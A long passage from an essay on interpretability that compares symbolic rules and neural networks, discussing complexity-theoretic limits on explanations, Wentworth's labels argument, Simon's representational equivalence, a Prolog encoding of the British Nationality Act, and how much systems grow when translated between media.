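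Even if every set of rules missed some of a network's behavior, that behavior might be worthless. For example, an explanation could be right about all of a model's translations and wrong only about its responses to random strings of characters. To show that the unexplained behavior is the valuable part, Cheng would need evidence about where explanations fail.

Cheng's practical advice is to limit what a model can access instead of trusting its training. This advice still holds despite these objections, because the current lack of a full explanation is enough to justify it.

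### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

Cheng cites a theorem from Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, which is a more careful statement about size. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. Let f be the model and let g be an explanation, meaning a simpler function that stands in for it. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if

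K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain constant c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. To prove it, suppose that g and f agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption.

The proof is short because the theorem nearly restates the definition. It assumes that an explanation gives an output for every input, that a simple explanation is one with a short program, and that a single error makes an explanation fail. K depends only on the function, not on the system that computes it, so the two-of-three neuron has the same K as the three clauses, however untidy its weights. A very large network may therefore have a short and perfect explanation if the function it computes is simple. There is no general way to calculate whether it is, because no algorithm computes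 K for every function.

The theorem therefore does little to support Cheng. Rao also proves that the shortest perfect explanation of f has length exactly K(f). This explanation is a program, which is a set of explicit rules, so a complete rule set always exists, though it may be very long.

The theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation goes wrong at least once, but not how often. For random yes-or-no functions, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This cannot be right as stated, because a program could list three quarters of the answers and output "no" for the rest. It would be about three quarters as long as the table and wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. Rao's method of proof does work for explanations shorter than about a sixth of the table, but only for random functions,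 and a language model is not one.

An explanation with errors can still be useful if people know how large the errors are. For example, where the earlier proof applies, "it returns the second input" is a simpler description of Bollig's second network than the network itself. The description is almost always slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough for anyone who needs the answer to within 1. Explanations can also cover only part of the input space. If a model's output changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, a single number, its output at a given point, approximates the output to within 0.1 for every input within 0.05 of that point.

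How much error is acceptable depends on the use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model. But a guarantee about a critical system may require a much more precise one. An explanation that is right on 999,999 inputs out of a million could be wrong on the one where the model does something dangerous.

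Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that covers systems with random outputs, such as language models. They measure performance by surprise, which is low when the model gives the true answer a high probability. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

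average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average C(y|x)

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y from the question x. The reason is that anyone who knows the probabilities can give likely answers short codes. The explanation and the code together then describe the answer, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. If that description takes 1,000 bits and the surprise is 200 bits, the explanation needs about 800.

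Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all hold at once. They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. The advice is sensible, but the inequality supports it less well than they suggest. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer itself. For a chatbot's one-page reply, the inequality therefore requires at most about a page of explanation, which people can read. It could require far more for an image generator, whose outputs run to millions of bits.

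### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture nearly the opposite of Cheng's thesis. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, if it falls within a certain class of explanatory complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". The main threat to both forms is what they call alien concepts, which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. Merely unfamiliar concepts don't count, because people might learn them with effort or a good explanation.

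They acknowledge that they give no arguments that the principle is true. They say mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers can't explain networks to people if most of what matters in them is beyond human understanding. This need is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

Their account of how networks generalize offers some indirect support. An equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions over time. Such regularities make data compressible, and a network does well on new cases to the extent that it has learned them. Networks trained on randomized data can memorize it but never generalize. So a network that generalizes has some internal structure that an explanation could describe.

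Cheng calls a language model's parameters both "incompressible" and remarkably effective. That combination is unlikely on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, because a network that had found no regularities would have nothing to apply to a new case. However, a description can be much shorter than the training data and still be far too long for a person to understand. Even a short description can be unhelpful, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

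Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare the principle to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps people with enough time, notes and tools could understand any intelligence in the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person who carried out every multiplication in a language model by hand would produce its answers but might learn nothing about why they were right. The comparison would need a similar theorem about understanding, and they leave both that theorem and the definition of the class to future work. The weak form is easier to investigate, because researchers can try to translate a model's concepts one at a time and measure how much of its behaviour the translations account for.

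## The view that size and training matter, and the medium does not

Defenders of symbols and defenders of tacit skill disagree about which medium is better, but both assume that the choice matters. Other researchers think people have mistaken the effects of size and training for effects of the medium. They argue that rules look clear because the usual examples are small and written by hand, and that a set of rules learned from data would be just as hard to understand as a language model if it captured as much.

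### Wentworth's labels argument

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning. In it, the season affects the chance of rain and of the sprinkler being on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

A program can calculate with this diagram. Suppose that at this time of year it rains with probability 0.3 and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.5, independently, and that the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of these happens. The probability of a wet pavement is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Someone who sees a wet pavement should raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.3, because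 the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

Now change the labels:

| Original label | Label in a model of sleep | Random string |
|---|---|---|
| season | season | vq7 |
| sprinkler | room temperature | k2x |
| rain | exercise | tt9 |
| wet pavement | sleep quality | b4m |
| slippery pavement | next day's productivity | zr1 |

The program never uses the labels, so replacing them doesn't change the arithmetic. Observing b4m raises the probability of tt9 from 0.3 to 0.46, and observing k2x brings it back down. Wentworth points out that the same code could model how room temperature and exercise affect sleep, so the mathematics is not specific to weather. A reader of the last column can still see that k2x and tt9 are rival explanations of b4m, but cannot tell what any of them represent.

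Wentworth grants that causal models were never meant to connect symbols to things, but argues that interpretability is about this connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds to trees, they count that as a success because they now know what the neuron stands for. The equivalent task for a causal model would be to delete the label "tree" and work out what the node corresponds to, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. Keeping the label doesn't help, because someone would still have to check that the node tracks trees. Wentworth even sees an advantage in networks, because people aren't tempted to think they understand parts that have no labels.

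### Removing the names from programs

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program computes, so software can be used to test how much labels matter. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models summarised Python programs with and without their original names. One program played Minesweeper. GPT-4o's summary identified the game when the names were present, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never gave their purpose. Across programs of this kind, GPT-4o's score for summarising a whole class (a unit of code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's score fell less, from 87.7 to 76.7.

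On programs from coding competitions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, and no model lost more than 6 points. One of these functions turns a word into a palindrome by replacing each mirrored pair of letters with whichever comes first in the alphabet, and the models recognised this whatever names the code used. So models can recognise a program's purpose from its structure when that purpose is mathematical, but they depend much more on names when the program is about something in the world.

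But the readers in this experiment were language models, and names may also have helped them recall programs from their training data. Le and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models to predict what the competition programs would output for new inputs. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old, memorised answer nine times with the original names, and five and three times under two renaming schemes. Some of the drop in the summaries may therefore have come from models failing to recall the programs.

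Relabelling is hard in a symbolic medium too. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) set almost exactly the task Wentworth describes. They asked three language models to restore the names in Java programs after a tool had replaced them with meaningless ones. In the best setting, the models recovered 16.42% of the names exactly. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since "logger" counts as a miss if the original was "log", and stronger models might do better. But the task was also easier than Wentworth's, because names from outside libraries stayed in place.

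### Large models that are supposed to be simple

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned whether rules, decision trees and linear models are transparent by nature. Lipton separates three things that people might mean by the word:

- A person can work through the whole model's calculations in a reasonable time.
- Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
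- People understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for instance, that it always reaches a unique solution.

People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time for a person to work through a model's calculations, but human capacity is so limited that a big enough model takes too long by any standard. Lipton concludes that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

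A person can understand one decision from a large decision tree without understanding the whole tree. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints reaches each one after 20 yes-or-no questions. A bank clerk could follow those questions to see why one applicant was refused a loan, without knowing how the tree classifies applicants in general.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. These weights can be a misleading guide to how much each input matters. Lipton notes that the weight for flu vaccination, for example, could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as networks, and those inputs can be hard to interpret. Lipton does consider linear models clearly better on the third meaning, because people can prove that their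 training converges and have no comparable guarantee for deep learning.

### Complexity that comes from the world

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues that a capable model has to be complicated whatever it is made of. An image network can build up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but a model that predicts text well has to represent everything people write about, real or imaginary. 1a3orn therefore expects that any model that predicts text as well as a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) will also be very hard to interpret at first.

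In the same post, 1a3orn argues that matrices are easier to interpret than networks of brain-like neurons that fire at different times, or weights stored in physical devices, where just reading the strength of a connection could be a huge job. If that is right, the medium does affect how easily a system can be interpreted, contrary to this view.

A theorem makes part of the argument precise. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Let K again be the length of the shortest program. If a predictor p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, then

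K(p) > n − c

for some constant c. To see why, build a sequence by running p at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it can't learn this sequence, and the sequence's complexity must be more than n. But a program for the sequence needs only p and a short instruction to flip the answer, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c.

This holds for both rules and weights, because K doesn't depend on the medium. But it doesn't show that a good model of text must be complicated, since such a model doesn't have to learn every sequence. A predictor that always answers 0 can learn a far more complex sequence, such as a million random digits followed by endless zeros. Parts of a complex program can also be easy to understand. Legg shows that roughly n bits are enough by combining a short procedure with one very long number. A person can understand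 the procedure, although it is too slow to be practical.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) uses the theorem to question whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence would stay understandable. The procedure for training a transformer is already fairly simple, yet it produces a complex model. Wyeth expects other short learning algorithms to do the same, but calls this intuitive speculation.

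None of this makes explanation hopeless. 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 calling the movements of the stars inscrutable, shortly before Kepler used Tycho Brahe's tables to find his laws. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) adds that networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But Kepler needed only a few short laws, while a model of human writing also has to store a vast number of separate facts that no short law will replace.

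### What hand design adds

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title of the post was too strong. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the program is easier to understand. If it takes a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody understands either. A symbolic medium could therefore have an advantage that stops being useful at the sizes people care most about.

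Other critics objected that labels in hand-designed systems are more than decoration. The value for "season" might come from a calendar and the value for "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. MYCIN got its Gram stain results from a physician's answers to written questions. Anyone can trace such a label to its source and often predict when it will fail. For example, a tree detector that looks for green pixels will miss bare trees in winter.

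Wentworth replied that variables in ordinary programs also stop matching what their names suggest, and that this causes many common bugs. For example, a sensor might report an open valve when the water is off at the mains. Such bugs are common, but an engineer who knows where the value comes from also knows where to look for the fault. Wentworth conceded that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when nobody designed the structure.

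Critics also pointed out that a causal model follows a known method of inference. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing probability calculations on a large causal diagram, they would call it a major advance, but with a causal model they know this from the start. Defenders of the view replied that causal models and neural networks are both circuits whose parts do known, local calculations. This only partly answers the objection. Even if a causal model's variables have random strings for names, a reader knows that 0.46 is the probability of tt9 and can work out why it rose from 0.3, whereas an activation of 0.46 in a neural network has no agreed role of this kind.

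Large engineered programs are also a problem for this view, because they show that size alone can't explain why networks are so much harder to understand. No single person understands every part of a modern game engine or of the software Pixar uses to render films, but teams repair and extend these programs all the time.

Defenders of the view answer that people wrote those programs piece by piece and knew what each piece was for. Nobody has written a program by hand that can do what a language model does, so a symbolic system with the same abilities would have to learn most of its structure from data. It might then have a billion nodes whose meanings nobody chose.

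### Symbolic programs that nobody wrote

Program synthesizers already produce small symbolic systems without a human author. A synthesizer searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a set of examples. Given examples such as turning [9, 2, 7, 1] into [1, 2, 7, 9], DreamCoder produces a sorting program whose functions have names like g1 and g2. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) reports that a successful synthesizer guarantees that its program meets the specification but does not explain how the program works. Language models often explain these programs wrongly, and the paper addresses this by adding meaningful names.

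These programs are good evidence that even small symbolic structures can be obscure when nobody designed them. But they keep their guarantee, and the labels argument doesn't affect it, because a proof checker checks only the form of each step and random names make no difference. Wentworth's argument is about explanation, so the defenders of symbols could be wrong about that and still be right about verification.

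Researchers who work on learned programs also partly address the problem of explanation by choosing the programs' building blocks themselves. If a handwriting system can only combine pen strokes, everything it learns is a way of drawing, and people can read it as one. This is plausible for handwriting, but it's much less clear who could choose suitable building blocks for a model that has to cover physics, etiquette and jokes.

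### Comparing systems of equal ability

Most comparisons are between a symbolic system that people designed and a network that learned, so the systems differ in how they were made as well as in their medium. A fairer test would train both kinds of system on the same data until they were equally accurate, remove any names, and give people the same amount of time to study each. Researchers could then measure how well people predict each system's outputs for new inputs, or how quickly they find a planted fault.

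If only size and training matter, people should do about equally well with a symbolic system and a non-symbolic one of similar accuracy and size. 1a3orn's argument implies that equally capable systems will be roughly equally complex anyway. Defenders of symbols should expect people to do better with the symbolic system, while Cheng would expect that system never to match the other's accuracy on the most valuable tasks. Le and colleagues changed the names but kept the medium the same, so their study doesn't test these predictions.

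One of Wentworth's critics, a program-synthesis researcher, offered Deep3 as a structured alternative to deep learning that matched the best character-level language models of its day. Systems like Deep3 could make the test possible on narrow tasks. But narrow tasks need smaller models, and Byrnes's example suggests that a symbolic medium helps most when models are small. If symbolic systems clearly did better on those tasks, that would refute the claim that the medium never matters, but it wouldn't show that anyone could understand a symbolic system as capable as today's language models.

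## The view that a medium sets costs and not absolute limits

Byrnes compared a program of 5 parameters with a network of 5,000 to ask how many resources a medium requires, not what it makes possible. Some researchers think media should generally be compared this way. In their view, two media can often hold the same information, but an operation that takes one step in one may take thousands in the other.

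### What a notation makes easy

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, illustrated the idea with numerals. Decimal notation breaks a number down into powers of ten, so it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten and 1,024 is not. Binary notation uses powers of two. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 1,024 is 10000000000, so it is easy to see that 1,024 is a power of two, because it is a 1 followed only by zeros.

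Someone who has only the decimal numeral can still find this out by halving 1,024 until they reach 1, which takes ten steps. Neither notation can be much worse than the other, because a person can quickly convert the number, do the work in the better notation and convert the answer back.

Conversion isn't always quick, though. A number can be written as its prime factors, so that 1,000 becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5. Multiplying two numbers in this notation only requires joining their lists, but adding them requires multiplying out each list and then factoring the sum. Factoring numbers with hundreds of digits is so slow that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. So two notations can hold the same information but make different operations easy, and converting between them can be easy in one direction and hard in the other. The same may be true of rules and weights.

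### Informational and computational equivalence

Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* gave the view its main terms. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if people or programs can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same amount of computation. Simon allowed the amounts to differ by a constant factor, because a computer that does everything ten times more slowly than another differs only in speed. A difference in representation makes some tasks harder relative to others.

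A vertical line cuts a rectangle into two squares, and a diagonal joins two opposite corners of the rectangle. With axioms of geometry, showing that the two lines cross means proving a theorem. With coordinates, the diagonal is y = x/2 and the vertical line is x = 1, so they meet at (1, ½). With a drawing, a person can see that they cross.

Simon defined a representation as a way of organising data together with the operations that are fast on it. The hardware doesn't determine either one. For example, a programmer can store a list in a memory that has only numbered locations by putting a symbol in location 17 and the number 25 in location 18, to show that the next symbol is in location 25. Similarly, a network's activations might hold structures that look nothing like a string of numbers, so we can't tell which operations are fast in a system just from knowing that it runs on weights.

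Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, measured such a difference with a problem about pulleys. A weight of 1 hangs from one end of a short rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps to hold up a heavier weight. Pulley A hangs from a long rope that runs over pulley B, then under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C is attached to the heavier weight. The problem is to work out how heavy that weight is if nothing moves.

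The short rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the long rope with a force of 2. The long rope therefore pulls up with 2 on each side of pulley C, which makes 4, and the short rope adds 1, for a total of 5.

Larkin and Simon solved a pulley problem twice, using the same rules of physics but arranging the facts differently. When the facts were a list of sentences, the solution took seven inferences and 138 checks of items in the list. The last inference took 31 of those checks because it required confirming that no other rope held the weight. When the facts were arranged by location, as in a diagram, there were never more than two neighbouring places to look, so the solution needed hardly any searching.

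The figure of 138 depends on reading the list in order, and a good index would reduce it. Larkin and Simon accept this, since they hold that efficiency depends jointly on the data, the rules and the way attention moves. Efficiency also depends on the reader. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for making inferences from them. If so, a trained reader needs less effort to understand a medium, and no single figure applies to all readers.

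### The price of a more expressive logic

The effort required also varies a great deal within a single medium. Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that states what a system knows in a formal language. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued that the more such a language can express, the harder it is to reason correctly in it.

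Brachman and Levesque (2005) trace much of the difficulty to incomplete knowledge. Suppose someone knows that one of two equations holds, but not which one, and wants to prove that y is greater than 0. They have to prove it separately for each equation. With n such pairs there are 2ⁿ cases, so each new pair doubles the work. Clever methods can often skip most of the cases, but not always.

Languages that guarantee fast reasoning do it by leaving this kind of knowledge out. Prolog is based on Horn clauses, which have at most one conclusion each. A Horn clause can state "Peter is in Rome if his plane has landed", but not "Peter is in Paris or Rome". This limit is not quite absolute, because Prolog is a general-purpose programming language. A programmer can write a program that works through the alternatives, but it then needs the extra computation that the restriction to Horn clauses avoided.

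Brachman and Levesque (1984) found in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* that the computation needed for one kind of inference was "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language, even when the language looked simple. "Symbolic" is therefore too broad a category for a single estimate of how much computation inference takes.

*The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) asks why designers shouldn't aim for a language as expressive as all of English, and answers that reasoning procedures for such languages may not work well in practice. Language models now reason in English, often well. This is consistent with the trade-off, which is about reasoning that is guaranteed to be correct. A language model gets both expressiveness and speed by giving up that guarantee.

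### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

By the late 1980s, some researchers were describing AI techniques as representational media in the same sense as clay tablets or maps. A merchant who calculates in a tray of dust can wipe out a mistake at once but can't easily carry the result anywhere. Wet clay is harder to correct, but it dries into a lasting record. Similarly, a neural network learns readily from examples but does badly on rare cases, while a symbolic program handles exceptions well but someone has to write it.

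One of their examples was a program from Imperial College London, which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe in detail. Under the first clause of the 1981 Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if their father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. This goes into Prolog almost word for word:

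- x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK, and x was born on date y, and y is on or after commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y.

Much of the Act consists of definitions like this one, so it suited Prolog well. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without legal help. The full version had about 500 rules. Vague phrases such as "good character" caused little trouble, because the program could give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Another clause lets a minister treat twelve months as six years. The team wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the minister decides to do this.

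The hardest part was a clause under which a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats "not P" as true whenever it fails to prove P. This works for exceptions, since a person whom no known exception covers is presumably not an exception. But if nobody knows who a baby's parents are, Prolog can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, which the Act is meant to grant in such cases.

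The team fixed this by counting the contrary as shown only if both parents are known and neither qualifies. The program then needed a way to establish that a parent was *not* a citizen. In principle, the team could have defined this by working through every provision of the Act, but they found the Act too large for that, so the program asks the user instead.

Other clauses cover people who would have become citizens if they had not died. The team wrote separate rules for the dead, which was tedious and made the program much longer. The drafters had worded the clauses this way to avoid writing out all those conditions.

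In January 1984 the team showed the program to officials from the Home Office who had helped to draft the Act. A user could ask whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. As with MYCIN, the user could type "why" to see the rules behind a question or "how" to see the rules behind an answer, in wording close to the Act's. The officials pointed out that such a program could help people draft laws as well as apply them.

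Its builders knew it contained a series of compromises. For example, they had assumed that an abandoned baby becomes a citizen on the day somebody finds it, although the Act implies the day of birth. Later sections of the Act also kept forcing them to revise earlier rules. Once there were hundreds of rules, they wrote, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck". An official could follow every rule on the screen without learning any of this, or knowing that "not" meant the program had failed to prove something. The explanations were faithful to the program, but checking the program against the Act was a separate and much larger job.

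### What makes two formats different

This view assumes that different media can hold the same information. The philosopher John Haugeland disputed this, arguing that the basic kinds, or genera, of representation differ in what they represent. Roth summarises his argument in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and a property. A silhouette of the Earth picks out neither, and shows only a pattern of light and dark from one viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

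Neither of them contains what the other represents, so translating between them requires what Haugeland called wits, meaning background knowledge of what usually produces such a pattern. Photographing a page of text doesn't remove that need, because the photograph records the words but doesn't represent what they are about.

Haugeland also considered whether distributed representations, such as those in neural networks, are a third genus, whose contents are associations. If they are, a rule extracted from a network expresses content that the network never represented, and the rule and the network are not informationally equivalent.

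A commenter on Roth's post objected that this depends on what "content" means. If it means the things a representation refers to, a picture and a sentence can both be about the Earth. Another commenter suggested a continuum that runs from scale models through photographs and the London Underground map to sentences. These are reasonable objections to sharply separate genera, but they don't refute the point about wits. A researcher who labels a pattern of activations "polite refusal" is still adding their own background knowledge.

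Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, instead define formats by the computations they allow. They compare formats to action figures, which differ in which joints move, how far they move, and whether moving one leg also moves the other. Formats likewise differ in which values each part can take and how changing one part limits the others.

Female baboons, for example, keep track of a complicated social hierarchy. Suppose the lowest of 20 ranked animals rises to the top. This takes a single move in a ranked list, but 19 changes in a set of separate sentences of the form "X outranks Y". The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed that the baboons use something like a tree diagram, which would explain why they adapt so quickly without showing the wider abilities that a language would give them.

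On this definition, formats trivially differ in how much work a task takes, because they count as different formats only if they make different operations available. Only research on a particular system can show which formats it has. Familiar examples may not help much. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn against carrying assumptions about diagrams, maps and written language over to brains and AI systems. Larkin and Simon limited their analysis to representations on paper.

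A single network may use several formats. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that language models represent some things by directions in the space of activations and others by the distances between activations, while some tokens are just arbitrary names for what they stand for. Distances can only represent something if an operation uses them. Attention does this by comparing the vectors for different tokens. A recurrent network, an older design, compresses everything it has read into one vector and has no such operation. Networks with attention and recurrent networks both run on weights, but they make different information accessible. If Mallory is right, a method that looks only for meaningful directions will miss the information that distances represent.

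Klein (2025) argues in *What do Language Models Model?* that the transformer architecture supports at best "linear" formats for processing, whereas human language relies on richer ones, and concludes that language models are models of their training text and not of human linguistic abilities. This sounds more like an absolute limit, but it concerns how a system produces sentences. Two systems could produce the same sentences in different formats, with one doing far more work.

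### When a cost amounts to a limit

The obvious objection to this view is that a task that takes too much work is impossible in practice. A computer that checks a billion cases per second needs about one second to check every combination of 30 either-or facts, more than 36 years for 60 facts, and thousands of times the age of the universe for 100. An engineer who has to approve a system this year can't use a proof that is possible only in principle. The view may also be impossible to disprove, since its defenders could describe any failure, however complete, as a task that needs more work.

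The distinction between difficulty and impossibility is still useful, because some difficulties shrink as technology improves. In 1983, the builders of the nationality program had microcomputers with 128 kilobytes of memory, which could hold only about 150 of its rules. Within three years, there were machines that could hold all of them. More memory would not have helped with defining every way of not being a citizen, because that took human labour. Faster machines also help little when the amount of computation doubles with every new fact.

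The useful evidence is therefore about how quickly the work of verifying and explaining a function grows with the function's size. A single comparison, like the 138 checks for the pulleys, can't distinguish a constant factor from an exponential one. Researchers would need to express the same functions in different media, make them steadily larger, and record the size of each version, the time a proof takes and how long people need before they can predict the outputs. They would also have to count the work of translating between media and of checking the translation. If rules and weights differed by the same factor on every task, Simon's constant factor would cover the difference and the choice of medium would matter little. If the gap widened with size on some tasks but not on others, the defenders of this view would be right, and they could say which tasks justify a change of medium. Size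 is the easiest of these measures to study, because mathematicians can sometimes prove how much a function must grow when translated into another medium.

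## How much a system grows when it is rewritten in another medium

A translation can preserve everything a system does and still be too big to be useful. Mathematicians have proved minimum sizes for some translations, mostly for systems with yes-or-no inputs.

### Most of 21 features

A neuron with 21 weights of 1 and a threshold of 11 can compute whether most of 21 features are true. It does this in the same way that a neuron computes whether at least two of three statements are true.

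If-then rules that go straight from features to the answer take up far more room. One such rule is "yes, if features 1 to 11 are all true". Dropping any condition would make the rule accept an input with only ten true features. The list needs a rule like this for every way of choosing 11 features out of 21, which makes 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each. None can be removed, because each is the only rule that covers the input where exactly its own 11 features are true.

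A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, and different routes through it can lead to the same test. For this function, the diagram only has to track how many features have been true and how many false. If two of the first six features are true, it doesn't matter which two, so all those routes can continue from the same point. A route ends once it reaches 11 true features or 11 false ones. Before that, it has between 0 and 10 of each, so the diagram contains 11 × 11 = 121 tests. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose routes never rejoin, and a tree for the same function contains 705,431 tests.

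A rule system can also count if its rules are allowed to draw intermediate conclusions. For example, if four of the first nine features are true and feature 10 is true, then five of the first ten are true. Two such rules for each question in the diagram make 242 rules. MYCIN's rules also worked in steps like this. The figure of 352,716 therefore results from forbidding intermediate conclusions, not from using symbols.

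| Medium | Size for 21 features | Size for 23 features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 21 weights and a threshold | 23 weights and a threshold |
| Decision diagram | 121 questions | 144 questions |
| Rules with intermediate conclusions | 242 rules | 288 rules |
| Rules straight to the answer | 352,716 rules | 1,352,078 rules |
| Decision tree | 705,431 questions | 2,704,155 questions |
| Table of all inputs | 2,097,152 rows | 8,388,608 rows |

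The last three sizes grow exponentially, so each added feature multiplies them by roughly the same number. The others grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, such as its square. The biggest gap in the table is therefore between different symbolic media, not between symbols and weights.

Ji and Darwiche (2026) describe another compact symbolic form in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*. It uses a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that moves the true values to the front. Each comparison replaces two values, A and B, with "A or B" followed by "A and B". After sorting, the eleventh value is true exactly when at least 11 of the inputs are. With the 21 features padded to 32 inputs, the network uses 191 comparisons.

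No single neuron can compute whether an odd number of features is true, whatever its weights, but a decision diagram can do this for 21 features with 41 decision nodes, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) cites a function that is harder for diagrams. It counts the true features and then returns the value of the feature whose position equals that count. A diagram that tests features in a fixed order needs exponential size for this function, because the answer depends on the value of an individual feature as well as the count.

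*The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026) notes that almost all yes-or-no functions need exponentially large ordered diagrams. The usual proof counts functions, and similar counting works for any medium. With 21 features, a function must give an answer for each of 2,097,152 inputs, so most functions need a description of about two million bits, whether it consists of rules or weights. The choice of medium can save much space only on the rare functions that have some regularity, which probably include most of the functions people want to compute.

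### Translating in both directions

Logical rules can be rewritten as a neural network that is only polynomially larger than the circuit of operations it replaces. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to replace each logical operation with one or a few ReLU units. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not A" is ReLU(1 − A), and "A and B and C" is ReLU(A + B + C − 2), which is 1 only if all three are true.

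Decision trees also grow little when rewritten as neural networks. *Sparse tree-based initialization for neural networks* (2022) gives a mathematically exact translation of a decision tree into a three-layer network. But computers round numbers, and the rounding errors can become serious when several of these networks are stacked.

Conversely, a ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree. The tree tests each unit in turn to see whether its sum is positive. If it is, the unit passes the sum on; otherwise, it outputs zero. Each combination of results reduces the network to a single linear formula. Bollig's second network has three hidden units, so there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations. The proof that its output stays close to the larger input covered only one of them.

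With 300 hidden units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units being on and off, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of them may never occur. If all 300 units are in one layer and the network has only two inputs, the possible inputs form a plane and each unit divides it along a line. 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces, so at most that many combinations can occur. But networks that process pictures or text have thousands of inputs, which raises the limit so much that it is of little use.

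Even a small tree of this kind may be hard to read, because each question is whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is positive, rather than something about a single feature, like "is the patient over 17?" A reader who can't interpret a unit in the network can't interpret a question about that unit.

Random forests, like networks, are easier to translate into than out of. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that a list of rules can be converted into an equivalent forest in linear time, but that some forests have no equivalent list of polynomial size. For example, the 21-feature function that needs 352,716 rules can be computed by a forest of 21 trees, each of which votes according to the value of one feature. Each of these trees is easy to read.

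### Knowledge compilation

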